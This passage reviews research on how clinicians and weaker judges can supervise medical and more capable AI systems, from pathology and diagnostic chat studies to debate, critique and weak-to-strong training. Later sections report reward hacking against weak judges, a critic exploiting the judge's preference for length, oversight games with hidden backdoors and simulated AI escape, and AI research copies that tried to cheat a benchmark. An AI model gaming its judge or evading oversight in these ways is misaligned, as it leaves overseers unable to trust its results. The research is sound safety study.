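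Other software of this kind has similar problems. Dawood, Branson and colleagues found in *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images* that models often learn signals that merely accompany a mutation. Their analysis covered 8,221 patients with four types of cancer, according to The Pathologist's *Are AI models cheating in biomarker predictions* (2026). If a mutation is common in high-grade tumours, for example, a model can score well by recognising high grade and then fail on a low-grade tumour with the mutation. For several markers, the models added only modestly to what a pathologist could infer from features such as grade. Dawood and colleagues consider the models usable with caution for triage, but not as substitutes for molecular tests.

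The laboratory therefore has to supervise EAGLE mainly by comparing its scores with sequencing results, separately for each grade and tumour site. To do this, the laboratory must also sequence some of the patients EAGLE classifies as negative. A random sample would be enough to estimate the error rate. Sequencing only the cases with uncertain scores would miss EAGLE's errors in cases it scored with high confidence.

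The same applies to software that predicts the result of a stain. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimate that their program, PulmoFoundation, could have replaced 44.5% of stain orders at a Chinese hospital with predictions, 96.6% of them correct. They chose the cutoffs using the same patients, so the estimate is probably optimistic. Campanella and colleagues, by contrast, set EAGLE's cutoffs on earlier patients.

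### Forecasts that only time can test

PulmoFoundation also predicts survival after lung cancer. In one group of 73 patients, it ranked pairs of patients correctly about 77% of the time (95% confidence interval 62% to 90%), but only two of the 73 had died. Guo and colleagues show that for a high-risk patient the program gave most weight to areas of dead tissue and other features that pathologists already associate with a poor outlook. That makes the forecast more plausible, but it doesn't let a pathologist check whatever the program adds to those known signs.

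One patient's outcome can't show whether the software's forecasts are accurate. If it puts the risk of relapse at 30% and the cancer returns, the forecast may still have been right. A hospital would have to follow many patients with similar scores for years. It would also have to record their treatment, because if doctors give high-risk patients stronger drugs and the drugs work, accurate forecasts will look too high.

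### Automation bias among pathologists

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate. Laboratories use this percentage to decide whether a sample contains enough tumour for gene testing, and the researchers set the minimum at 25%. The experts had a ten-second countdown for half the images.

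The AI's advice brought experts' estimates closer to the truth on average. But it also led them to move from the right side of the 25% line to the wrong side in 38 of 560 estimates (7%), and from wrong to right in only 29. The harmful switches were equally common with and without the countdown (19 each), but the final estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with it and 19 points without it. Experts also gave the AI's estimate more weight when they were rushed, and less if they had more years of experience.

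The 7% is a share of all estimates, including those where the AI was right, so it can't be compared with the rates at which radiologists followed wrong advice. Nobody repeated the task without AI, so some of the switches may be ordinary inconsistency in estimates near the cutoff.

Later experiments tested other diagnoses but did not vary time pressure. Guo and colleagues had eight pathologists read 658 lung cases with and without PulmoFoundation, four weeks apart. The AI was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 assisted readings, and the pathologist's final answer matched its error in 93 of them. In 81 of these, the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI, so only 12 had switched from a right answer. But the pathologists had been right unaided in fewer than 40 of the 120 readings, so the wrong advice led them to abandon roughly a third of the correct answers they could have used to catch the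 AI's errors.

Under-reliance caused far more errors than over-reliance in this trial. Pathologists were right in 83.2% of readings alone and 91.7% with the AI, but the AI alone was right in 97.7%. By subtraction, pathologists gave a wrong answer in about 340 readings where the AI had shown them the right one, and corrected the AI's mistake in 26. The AI's lead might be smaller in daily practice. When Guo and colleagues moved from stored slides to consecutive patients, the program's accuracy at predicting spread to the lymph nodes fell from 0.975 to 0.849, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

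AI also helped the eight pathologists who read the laryngeal biopsies find more of the invasive cancers (88.8%, up from 82.7%). But in 19 of 312 assisted readings of cancers, both the pathologist and the AI missed the cancer, and in five of those the same pathologist had found it without AI. The software had marked all 19 predictions as low confidence, but less experienced pathologists followed some of them anyway, so Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues suggested adding a pop-up alert.

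### Does oversight depend on keeping the skill?

Gitau expects that as the software takes over routine reading, pathologists will lose the practice they need to recognise its errors. Gitau therefore argues that hospitals should maintain pathologists' skill at reading cells and tissue by eye, because "human expertise in the domain is a prerequisite for meaningful oversight". Gitau argues this from principle and offers no measurements of pathologists' skill over time.

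The case for practice without AI is most convincing for diagnoses like those in the larynx, where the pathologist's own reading of the slide is the only check available on the day. It is weaker for sentinel nodes, where a stain caught what AI-assisted pathologists had missed. It is weaker still for *EGFR*, where even the best pathologist needs sequencing to know whether EAGLE is right, though she still needs enough skill to reject a sample that is mostly blood. A hospital with limited time for practice without AI should probably spend it on diagnoses that no stain or gene test can confirm.

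## Can a clinician supervise an AI that interviews patients and plans their care?

A radiologist or pathologist who checks an AI can look at the same image it analysed. A clinician supervising an AI that interviews patients cannot check it this way, because the AI chooses the questions and the clinician sees only the answers to them.

Suppose a man tells an AI that he has been short of breath for two days. The AI asks about cough, fever and smoking, then writes a clear note that suggests a chest infection. It never asks about a recent long flight or a swollen leg, either of which could point to a blood clot in the lung. Everything in the note is true and the diagnosis follows from it, so a physician can't find the mistake by checking what the note contains. She has to think of the missing question herself, because the note doesn't show what the AI failed to ask. She could then use the full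 transcript to confirm the omission, but the transcript wouldn't prompt her to look for it.

### Interview first, physician later

Google's research system AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) interviews patients by text chat and can plan their treatment. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* summarises a 2026 study by Liévin and colleagues in which AMIE and 21 primary care physicians managed simulated patients over several visits. AMIE's plan for the first visit was appropriate in 95% of cases and the physicians' in 72%.

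*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of AMIE with guardrails, which leaves all individual medical advice to a physician. AMIE first takes the patient's history and forms a list of possible diagnoses, then asks further questions to choose between them. At the end it summarises what it has learned and invites the patient to correct or add to it. A second program checks every message before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contains a diagnosis or a recommendation for that patient.

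AMIE then writes a standard clinical note with the patient's account, any measurements, an assessment and a plan. It also drafts a message to the patient. A physician later reads both alongside the transcript. She can edit the note and the message, then either send the message or request a follow-up consultation.

Actors played patients in 60 scenarios to test the design. In each scenario, the patient was interviewed separately by AMIE, by one of 20 early-career primary care physicians, and by one of 20 nurse practitioners or physician assistants, who often work under a physician's supervision. Like AMIE, the human interviewers had to withhold advice and write a note. Twenty physicians with more experience reviewed the results without knowing who had done the interview, and a separate group of physicians rated the quality.

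| | AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| First diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Messages approved, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |
| Cases where edits improved the diagnoses | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20.0% |

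The comparison probably understates what the human interviewers can do, because they had no training in this unusual task and physicians in particular are used to giving advice during an interview.

The last row matters most for supervision. The reviewing physicians' edits improved AMIE's diagnoses in four of the 60 cases and made them worse in 13. Edits that changed the quality of the diagnoses therefore helped only about one time in four, far below the break-even point. Edits to the plans had more mixed results, tending to worsen AMIE's choice of tests but improve its follow-up recommendations.

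Vedadi and colleagues suggest that some of the decline could be regression towards the mean, since a very high first rating is more likely to be followed by a lower one than a higher one. The reviewers also had no training in the task and may have been writing for a different kind of clinic than the raters had in mind. Even so, the result fits the earlier finding that physicians could no longer improve newer models' answers on HealthBench.

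The reviewers did correct details that AMIE had invented or misreported. Such errors can be serious. In one case, AMIE left out a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen, then cited the absence of that pain as evidence against an inflamed gallbladder. A reviewer can catch this kind of mistake by comparing the note with the transcript, where the patient mentions the pain.

Questions the AI fails to ask are harder to assess. For each scenario, examiners had listed ten "red flag" items that an interviewer might ask about. AMIE covered 64.2% of them on average, and the two human groups covered 40.0% and 51.7%. A good clinician wouldn't ask every question on the list, so not every omission is an error. But the reviewers approved 56 of AMIE's 60 messages, and the study didn't measure how many of those interviews lacked a question that would have changed the diagnosis. Researchers could measure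 how often reviewers notice such an omission by making the AI skip a decisive question in some interviews, much as Pesapane's team planted wrong recommendations in mammograms.

Reviewing an AMIE case took physicians about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. At that rate, a physician could handle five patients in the time three consultations took. The time saved over an ordinary visit could be smaller, since talking is usually faster than typing. Physicians found the editing mentally demanding, partly because AMIE's notes were long.

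### A physician watching every chat

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE on real patients at a primary care clinic in Boston. One hundred adults chatted with it up to five days before an urgent-care appointment. This version did tell patients about possible diagnoses, as topics to discuss at the appointment.

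A physician watched each chat live through screen sharing. She could stop it if she saw a risk of harm to the patient or others, serious distress caused by the chat, or potential for clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. No physician had to stop a chat, but with only 100 chats, the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%. The study also excluded emergencies, pregnant patients and mental health complaints, so it left out many of the chats most likely to be stopped.

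The supervisors made remarks to patients three times. One corrected AMIE's claim that a past operation was yet to happen, and another clarified when the patient should seek emergency care. In the third case, the supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, and the patient turned out not to have one. A later reviewer could easily miss such a gap in the questioning. Even if she noticed it, she would have to contact the patient again, and in a real emergency the delay could be dangerous.

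Ninety-eight of the patients went on to their appointments. Eight weeks later, three physicians used the patients' records to establish the final diagnosis. AMIE's list of up to seven possibilities had included that diagnosis, or something very close, in 88 cases (90%). It was among the first three in 73 cases (75%) and came first in 55 (56%). For 52 patients, however, no test had confirmed the diagnosis. Many of these diagnoses were the judgement of the treating clinician, who had received AMIE's list before the visit and may have been influenced by it.

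Blinded raters judged AMIE's diagnoses and the treating clinicians' equally good in 67 cases, preferred the clinicians' in 18 and preferred AMIE's in 13. For plans, they preferred the clinicians' in 26 cases and AMIE's in 25. The clinicians' plans were more practical and cost-effective, which is unsurprising because AMIE had only its chat with the patient, while the clinicians could use that chat, examine the patient and read the medical record.

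The appointment was probably a better safeguard than the live supervisor, because a clinician who meets the patient can ask her own questions and doesn't have to rely on the AI having asked the right ones. The guardrailed design saves time by removing this second interview in most cases.

The second interview can also lose its independence. Clinicians in Boston said that AMIE's summary let them spend the visit verifying information instead of gathering it. This is efficient, but a clinician who only verifies the AI's account is less likely to raise something it left out. In 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, clinicians reported having no chance to read the transcript or summary before the visit. Those patients got a more independent interview, but if the clinic had relied on clinicians to check the AI's work, nobody would have checked it.

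A clinic that saves time by reviewing only the interviews in which the AI is unsure may miss wrong diagnoses. Brodeur and colleagues found that AMIE's confidence rose during a chat whether or not its final diagnosis was right, and that AMIE was no more accurate when it was more confident. When it was heading toward a wrong diagnosis, asking more questions didn't help it correct the error.

Newer versions will gather more of the evidence. Google reports that AMIE can now hold video consultations, interpret what it sees and hears, and guide the patient through a virtual physical examination. A text transcript wouldn't show whether the patient pressed on the right part of the abdomen or winced while doing so. The supervisor would have to watch the recording, which could take as long as the consultation.

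### When the AI checks the clinician

In the opposite arrangement, a person interviews the patient and the AI looks for mistakes. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, does this with a tool called AI Consult. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Michigan Public (2026) describes an officer who heard a whoosh in an infant's heartbeat and credits AI Consult with helping her catch a heart defect she would otherwise have missed. The AI couldn't hear the heartbeat, so it relied on what she typed.

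The tool described in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o to review each section of the electronic record, such as the history or the diagnosis, in the background after the officer finishes it. A green mark means no concerns, and a yellow bell offers optional advice. A red alert interrupts the officer, who must read and acknowledge it before continuing.

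Penda needed several attempts to get the timing of the check right. It first considered running the check when the officer sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan and found it awkward to reverse. An AI that can spot an unasked question can also list dozens that don't matter, and early versions raised so many red alerts about missing parts of the history that Penda had to make the rule more lenient.

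Staff from Penda and OpenAI carried out the study, which covered 39,849 visits. Independent physicians rated a sample of the records. Officers with AI Consult made 32% fewer errors in history-taking, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. The drop in history-taking errors is encouraging because it suggests that an AI can prompt a clinician to ask what she has left out while the patient is still in the room. But the raters saw only the written record, so some of the improvement may come from officers writing down answers they would have obtained anyway.

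Outside researchers then joined Penda staff to run a randomised trial in 16 Penda clinics. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports the trial, which assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included patients returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or being harmed by a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. Two of the Penda authors hold stock options in the company, but an independent panel of physicians judged this outcome without knowing which officers had the tool.

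| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Deaths or hospital admissions | 14 | 17 |
| Median consultation | 11 minutes | 11 minutes |

Expert reviewers rated the AI group's records higher, with 1.74 times the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis and 1.71 times for the treatment plan. The rate of treatment failure did not differ significantly between the groups. The raw rate was slightly higher with AI, but after adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower (95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher). The adjustment matters because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics, and the largest clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other.

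This is the Kenyan trial that Ranji cited in his objection to the *JAMA* essay. His caution is fair, but the trial can't establish that the tool had no effect. It had enough patients to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, which few primary care interventions could achieve. The result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

The officers also ignored much good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 91.8% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in 57.3%. The experts judged the officers' decision about whether to follow it unjustified in 71.6% of cases. Patients may therefore have missed some of the benefit because the officers relied on the tool too little. The language model costs about four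 US cents per patient.

### What each kind of supervision can catch

These designs differ mainly in when someone checks the work, which determines whether there is still time to ask the patient another question.

| Timing | Example | What the check can catch | Cost in clinician time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | Physician watches AMIE's chats in Boston | Missing questions and dangerous replies during the chat | One physician for the whole chat |
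| Delayed | Physician reviews guardrailed AMIE's notes | Errors in the note, diagnosis or plan before the patient gets advice | About 60% of a text consultation |
| On request | Clinical officer asks the first version of AI Consult | Errors in cases where the officer asks for help | Little, and none when nobody asks |
| Continuous, by AI | Current version of AI Consult | Gaps and errors in the record during the visit | Time to read and act on alerts |

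Continuous supervision by a physician makes sense for a first trial but saves no labour, since she could have interviewed the patient herself. The telehealth company Alan uses a compromise for its chatbot Mo, which Vedadi and colleagues describe. A general practitioner has to rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes and can edit replies or take over. One doctor can presumably follow several chats this way, but the patient may read a bad reply before the doctor does.

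On-request supervision takes the least work, but somebody has to realise that a case needs it. Officers used the first version of AI Consult, which ran only when they clicked a button, in about 60% of visits, so Penda made the next version run automatically. When a human supervises the AI, the request often has to come from the AI. ASHABot, a chatbot for community health workers in India, passes questions it can't answer to nurse-midwives, who vote on a reply. This works for questions that the chatbot flags as too hard, but a trigger based on confidence wouldn't have helped with AMIE's wrong diagnoses in Boston.

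Delayed review is the most likely to spread, because it saves time and keeps a physician responsible for the advice. A clinic could make it safer by having the note list important questions the AI didn't ask, and by letting the reviewer send the patient a question before deciding. Physicians who tested the guardrailed version wanted more than its two options for following up with patients.

A clinic could also have a second AI monitor the interview and suggest missing questions before the patient leaves the chat, as AI Consult does for clinical officers. Nobody in these studies tried this on an AI interviewer. It would take little clinician time, but if the second model had learned to take a history the same way as the first, it might miss the same questions.

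## Can AI help an expert judge a more capable AI?

A second AI that suggests missing questions would be a simple form of scalable oversight, a family of methods meant to let a weaker judge supervise a more capable AI accurately. These methods are based on the idea that judging an answer is often easier than producing it, just as checking a completed sudoku is easier than solving one. An AI might make judging even easier by showing the judge which part to check.

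A hospital could use these methods to decide whether to accept a single diagnosis. AI developers also want to use them to train models, with the judge's verdicts as rewards. If the judge approves wrong answers, the model learns to produce more of them.

### One patient, four methods

Take again the man who has been short of breath for two days. Suppose the AI now has his whole record, including a chest X-ray, blood tests and a nurse's note that one calf is swollen. It diagnoses a chest infection, but he has a blood clot in the lung. A family doctor, who knows less about lungs than the AI does, must accept or reject the diagnosis.

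She could ask the AI to explain itself. In this method, which researchers call consultancy, a single model argues for an answer and responds to the judge's questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that people who decide at work whether to accept a model's answer are often already in this position. But the doctor hears only one side, and the AI may never mention the calf.

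The smallest improvement is to add a critique, in which a second model reads the record and the diagnosis and lists what is wrong with the diagnosis. It might write that an infection doesn't explain the swollen calf, and the doctor can then check the nurse's note without having to think of the clot first. But the critic must be better than she is at spotting a wrong diagnosis, and she must check its objections rather than trust them.

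In a debate, two equally capable models argue for opposite answers over a few rounds, and the doctor picks the winner. The model arguing for a clot has a strong incentive to mention the calf. In training, the winner also earns a reward. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues, who proposed the method in 2018, hoped this would make telling the truth as convincingly as possible the best strategy for both sides. This works only if a lie is harder to defend than to refute in front of this particular judge, and the two models don't cooperate to mislead her.

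Task decomposition replaces the hard question with several easier ones: whether the man has a fever, whether the X-ray shows a patch typical of infection, whether the blood tests fit the diagnosis, and whether anything in the record doesn't fit it. The doctor or a model answers each question from the record, and someone combines the answers. The method assumes that the questions cover everything that matters, so leaving out the last one could let the wrong diagnosis pass every check.

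In weak-to-strong training, the doctor labels several thousand old records with her own diagnoses, some of them wrong, instead of checking the stronger model's diagnosis in each case. Developers then train the model on her labels. Ideally, it learns to recognise the diseases without copying her errors. This is plausible if the model already knows a lot about lung disease and her mistakes follow no pattern. But if she misses clots whenever the patient also has a cough, the model may learn to miss clots in those patients too.

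### Sandwiching and the early results

Researchers can test these methods only if someone knows the right answers. In a design called sandwiching, non-experts supervise a model that is more capable than they are but less capable than experts, and the experts score the result. A hospital could have family doctors supervise a model on lung cases, then ask lung specialists to score the decisions. The method succeeds if the family doctors, with the model's help, decide as well as the specialists would.

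This design needs experts who are better than the model. Where models already beat specialists, a biopsy or later follow-up would have to take the specialists' place. Many experiments avoid the problem by using questions with known answers. They also save money by using a weaker AI as the judge instead of a human.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) reviews the first experiments on debate. In 2022, short debates between people did not significantly improve judges' accuracy on questions about long stories. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had AI models debate similar questions. The debaters could quote from the story, but the judges could not read it. Judges were more accurate after a debate than after questioning a single adviser.

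Kenton, Siegel and colleagues then tested AI judges on nine sets of questions. Debate beat consultancy on every type of task, but the consultant was a poor adviser because it had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Compared with the judge answering alone, debate clearly helped only when the judge couldn't see the source text. A judge who could read the text did better than one who read a debate about it. On mathematics, logic and general knowledge, where the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate helped little or not at all.

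Much of debate's benefit may therefore come from finding evidence. That would help a doctor who has ten minutes to read a 300-page record, but not one who has read all of it and still can't interpret it.

The same experiments also tested a stronger model that argues for the answer it believes. In consultancy, the judge was about as easily convinced when the model was wrong as when it was right. In a debate, the judge was much better at rejecting the model's wrong answers but somewhat worse at accepting its right ones. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the model is wrong. If it is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases and a debate helps the doctor catch 20 more of those errors, the benefit disappears once the debate also leads her to reject 20 more of the 950 right answers, or about 2%. This assumes that both kinds of error do equal harm.

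### Answer what you know and defer on the rest

The most encouraging early result came from a 2022 sandwiching experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues. People who chatted with an unreliable language model answered difficult questions better than the model alone or people without it. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the conversations and suggest a less encouraging explanation. On factual questions, people may have answered the ones they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest.

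People sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that ended in a right answer and 5.6 in those that ended in a wrong one. They did best when they sent none. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations, so this pattern doesn't prove that people were deferring. But the pattern did not appear in questions about long stories that nobody had time to read, where people could not have known the answers beforehand.

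Suppose a doctor knows the answers to 30 of 100 questions, and a model gets 75% right both on those 30 and on the other 70. If she answers her 30 and copies the model on the rest, she scores 82.5%, which beats the model's 75%, but she hasn't caught any of its errors on the 70 questions she couldn't answer. If the model's accuracy rises to 99%, the same strategy scores 99.3%, only 0.3 points more than the model alone.

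Recchia and colleagues then ran a preliminary experiment in which 192 people chatted with GPT-3.5 about questions too hard for most of them. The model alone was right 75% of the time, and people with its help were right 69% of the time. Other participants, who also saw a short argument for each of the two possible answers, were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model alone.

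The main study gave people far more time. It recruited 106 British freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions each, over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants:

1. said how likely each answer was;
2. saw GPT-4's answer, knowing that it was right most of the time but not always, and revised their estimate;
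3. spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using AI;
4. gave a final estimate.

Half of the participants also received a list of questions to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer. Participants with the list were right 73% of the time, those without it 74%, and GPT-4 75%. Each participant did roughly 16 hours of research and, on average, ended up no more accurate than someone who accepted every GPT-4 answer.

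Online research raised participants' confidence in GPT-4's answer even when the answer was wrong, though by less than when it was right. Many took a lack of contrary evidence as support for the answer. One who backed a wrong answer reported finding "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of the research questions it suggested were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

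A specialist would probably search better than these participants, and GPT-4 is now an old model. But a doctor checking a diagnosis is in a similar position if she sees the AI's answer first and then looks for reasons to doubt it. If she searches the breathless man's record for signs of infection, she will find several, but none rules out a clot.

### When a critic helps

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested critics on 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles for which a computer could establish the right answer. A strong model proposed a solution, and a critic, another copy of the same model, agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The study compared this setup with consultancy, in which the strong model defended its own solution without a critic.

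The third column of the table shows the change in the judge's score, which gives equal weight to recognising right solutions and recognising wrong ones. The last two columns show the share of the judge's correct verdicts for which it had checked the solution itself.

| Debater and judge | Task | Points gained with a critic | Checked, no critic | Checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
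| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The critic helped in the first three pairs, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. In those pairs, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the last two pairs it was hardly better, and the judge checked much less once it had a critic's opinion.

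In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe one case where a critic corrected the judge and one where it failed to. In the first, the judge had accepted a faulty program after working through the problem's sample inputs. The critic offered a new input that would make the program fail, and the judge traced the program on that input and changed its verdict. In the second, the critic correctly said that a program failed when its input was zero. The judge made a table of checks that wrongly showed the program as having a special rule for zero, and confidently dismissed the objection.

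A full debate had no measurable benefit over a single critique, which is convenient for a busy clinic. Before relying on an AI critic, a hospital could test it on old cases with known outcomes to see whether it spots wrong diagnoses better than the hospital's doctors do. It could also observe whether doctors check the critic's objections against the record or just read them. However, five pairs of models are too few to establish a general rule, and it is much easier to verify that a program fails on a given input than to resolve a disputed diagnosis.

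### Debates with people as judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people on ten unfamiliar topics in science and technology. About half started with a false belief about their topic, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

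Debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is still only somewhat better than a coin toss. A single adviser made no significant difference (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate before giving a final answer added nothing. If the same is true of doctors, a hospital might do better to count a panel's independent votes than to have the panel reach a consensus.

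Weaker AI models had mixed results as judges. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. A hospital that replaced its human judge with a cheaper model would therefore have to test that particular model.

In these experiments, the single adviser argued for the wrong statement half the time, whereas a good medical AI is usually right. So a harder test is whether people who read a debate do better than people who accept the AI's best answer. Recchia and colleagues knew of no public experiment in which human judges had passed this test with a leading model, and Carro and colleagues didn't run that comparison.

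### What happens as the gap grows

A method that works for a slightly weaker judge may fail for a much weaker one. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured this by having AI models play games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent from deceiving it. They used Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the overseer's rating at a game is *G* and the opponent's is *H*, the overseer's chance of winning is

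1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

Equal players each win half the time, and a player 400 points behind wins about one game in 11. Engels and colleagues also rated each model's general ability, then estimated how skill in each role rises with general ability. This matters because a model 400 points stronger in general may have a much larger or smaller advantage at a particular game.

They then calculated the chance of success for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which supervises the next. Every step has to succeed. The table shows the results for a total gap of 400 points in general ability, using the best number of steps for each game.

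| Game | What the overseer must do | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the correct side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious function | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

Debate appears to have the highest success rate only because a judge who guesses will be right half the time. Success generally fell as the gap in general ability grew, but the reasons varied. In debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters gained little. In Backdoor Code, greater ability helped the attacker more than the overseer. A hospital therefore can't tell from the gap in general ability alone how well its doctors can supervise a model.

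The models were following instructions to play a role, whereas a medical AI that misses a clot is usually just mistaken. These success rates are therefore a poor guide to how often doctors would catch its errors. They are more relevant to a model that has learned to win its judge's approval.

### Training a model against a weak judge

A model can learn to win approval without anyone telling it to deceive. If developers reward it whenever a weak judge accepts its answer, it will gradually find the kinds of wrong answer that the judge accepts, a problem called reward hacking. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether a critic prevents this. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the rewards.)

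In one experiment, researchers trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with the weaker Flash Lite as judge. Without a critic, the rewards kept rising while the judge became worse at recognising correct answers, and the model's accuracy eventually fell. With a critic trained alongside the model, the judge remained reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% when training used the actual answers. The longer period of stability matters more than the two-point gain in peak accuracy, because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

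The critic also learned to exploit the judge's preference for length. In early runs, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. Limiting critiques to 150 words solved the problem but left less room for useful explanation. A critic trained to win doctors' approval might exploit other weaknesses in their judgement, such as a preference for confident language.

Weak-to-strong training has no such exchange of arguments, so the result depends on what the strong model learns from its weaker teacher's labels. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues found that a strong model can outperform the weaker model that labelled its training data. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) gives the example of a student that starts at 60% accuracy, learns from a teacher with 70%, and ends at 75%. It attributes this to complementary knowledge, meaning that the student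 learns some of what the teacher knows and already knew things the teacher doesn't. A student has less to gain if its knowledge has the same gaps as its teacher's.

Researchers score such training by the share of the performance gap it recovers:

(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (best possible accuracy − teacher's accuracy).

Here, the best possible accuracy is what the strong model reaches when it trains on correct labels. If a doctor's labels are 70% accurate, the best possible accuracy is 90%, and the model reaches 80% after training on her labels, the score is 0.5.

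Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that two human researchers reached a score of 0.23 in seven days with a pair of small models. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 on the same problem in five days. The copies' best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, but made no significant difference when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, a full-sized commercial model. Some copies also tried to cheat. One skipped the weak teacher and told the strong model to choose the most common answer. The human researchers caught this, but they had an objective score and could inspect the method. A hospital that trained a diagnostic model on its doctors' labels would need correct diagnoses from another source to calculate the score.

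### Few tests with clinicians

Few studies have tested these methods in medicine, and nobody seems to have published a trial in which clinicians judge debates about diagnoses and follow-up shows which side was right. Recchia and colleagues gave their surgery questions to freelancers. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19, but its judges were members of the American public. They were more accurate with debate than with a single adviser, even when they had strong prior beliefs.

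Task decomposition has had the most detailed clinical test. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that splits the summary of a hospital stay into single claims, finds the relevant passages in the patient's record, and has a language model compare each claim with those passages. In one example, an AI-written summary stated that doctors had put a patient on a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock, but the record showed that they had done it for a procedure.

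Twenty-five clinicians checked 13,290 statements about 100 patients against medical records, with three clinicians checking each statement. The AI system VeriFact agreed with their combined verdict up to 92.7% of the time, while clinicians agreed with one another at most 88.5% of the time. But most statements were true and easy to confirm. Where at least one clinician thought the record did not support a statement, the clinicians agreed only about a third of the time. Their combined verdict was therefore least reliable for the statements that matter most to a supervisor.

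The clinicians spent 1,618 hours on this work, about two and a half minutes per check. A short summary can contain 30 claims, which would take a doctor over an hour to check. Splitting a summary into claims makes each judgement easier but requires many more judgements, so hospitals would want a model to make most of them.

It also does little about omissions. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) reports on eight ways of using language models to judge clinical notes. The models were good at detecting added or altered facts, but hardly better than chance at distinguishing a complete note from one with a fact removed. A critic with the full record is more likely to notice that a note leaves out the swollen calf, but only if it looks for what the note should have contained.

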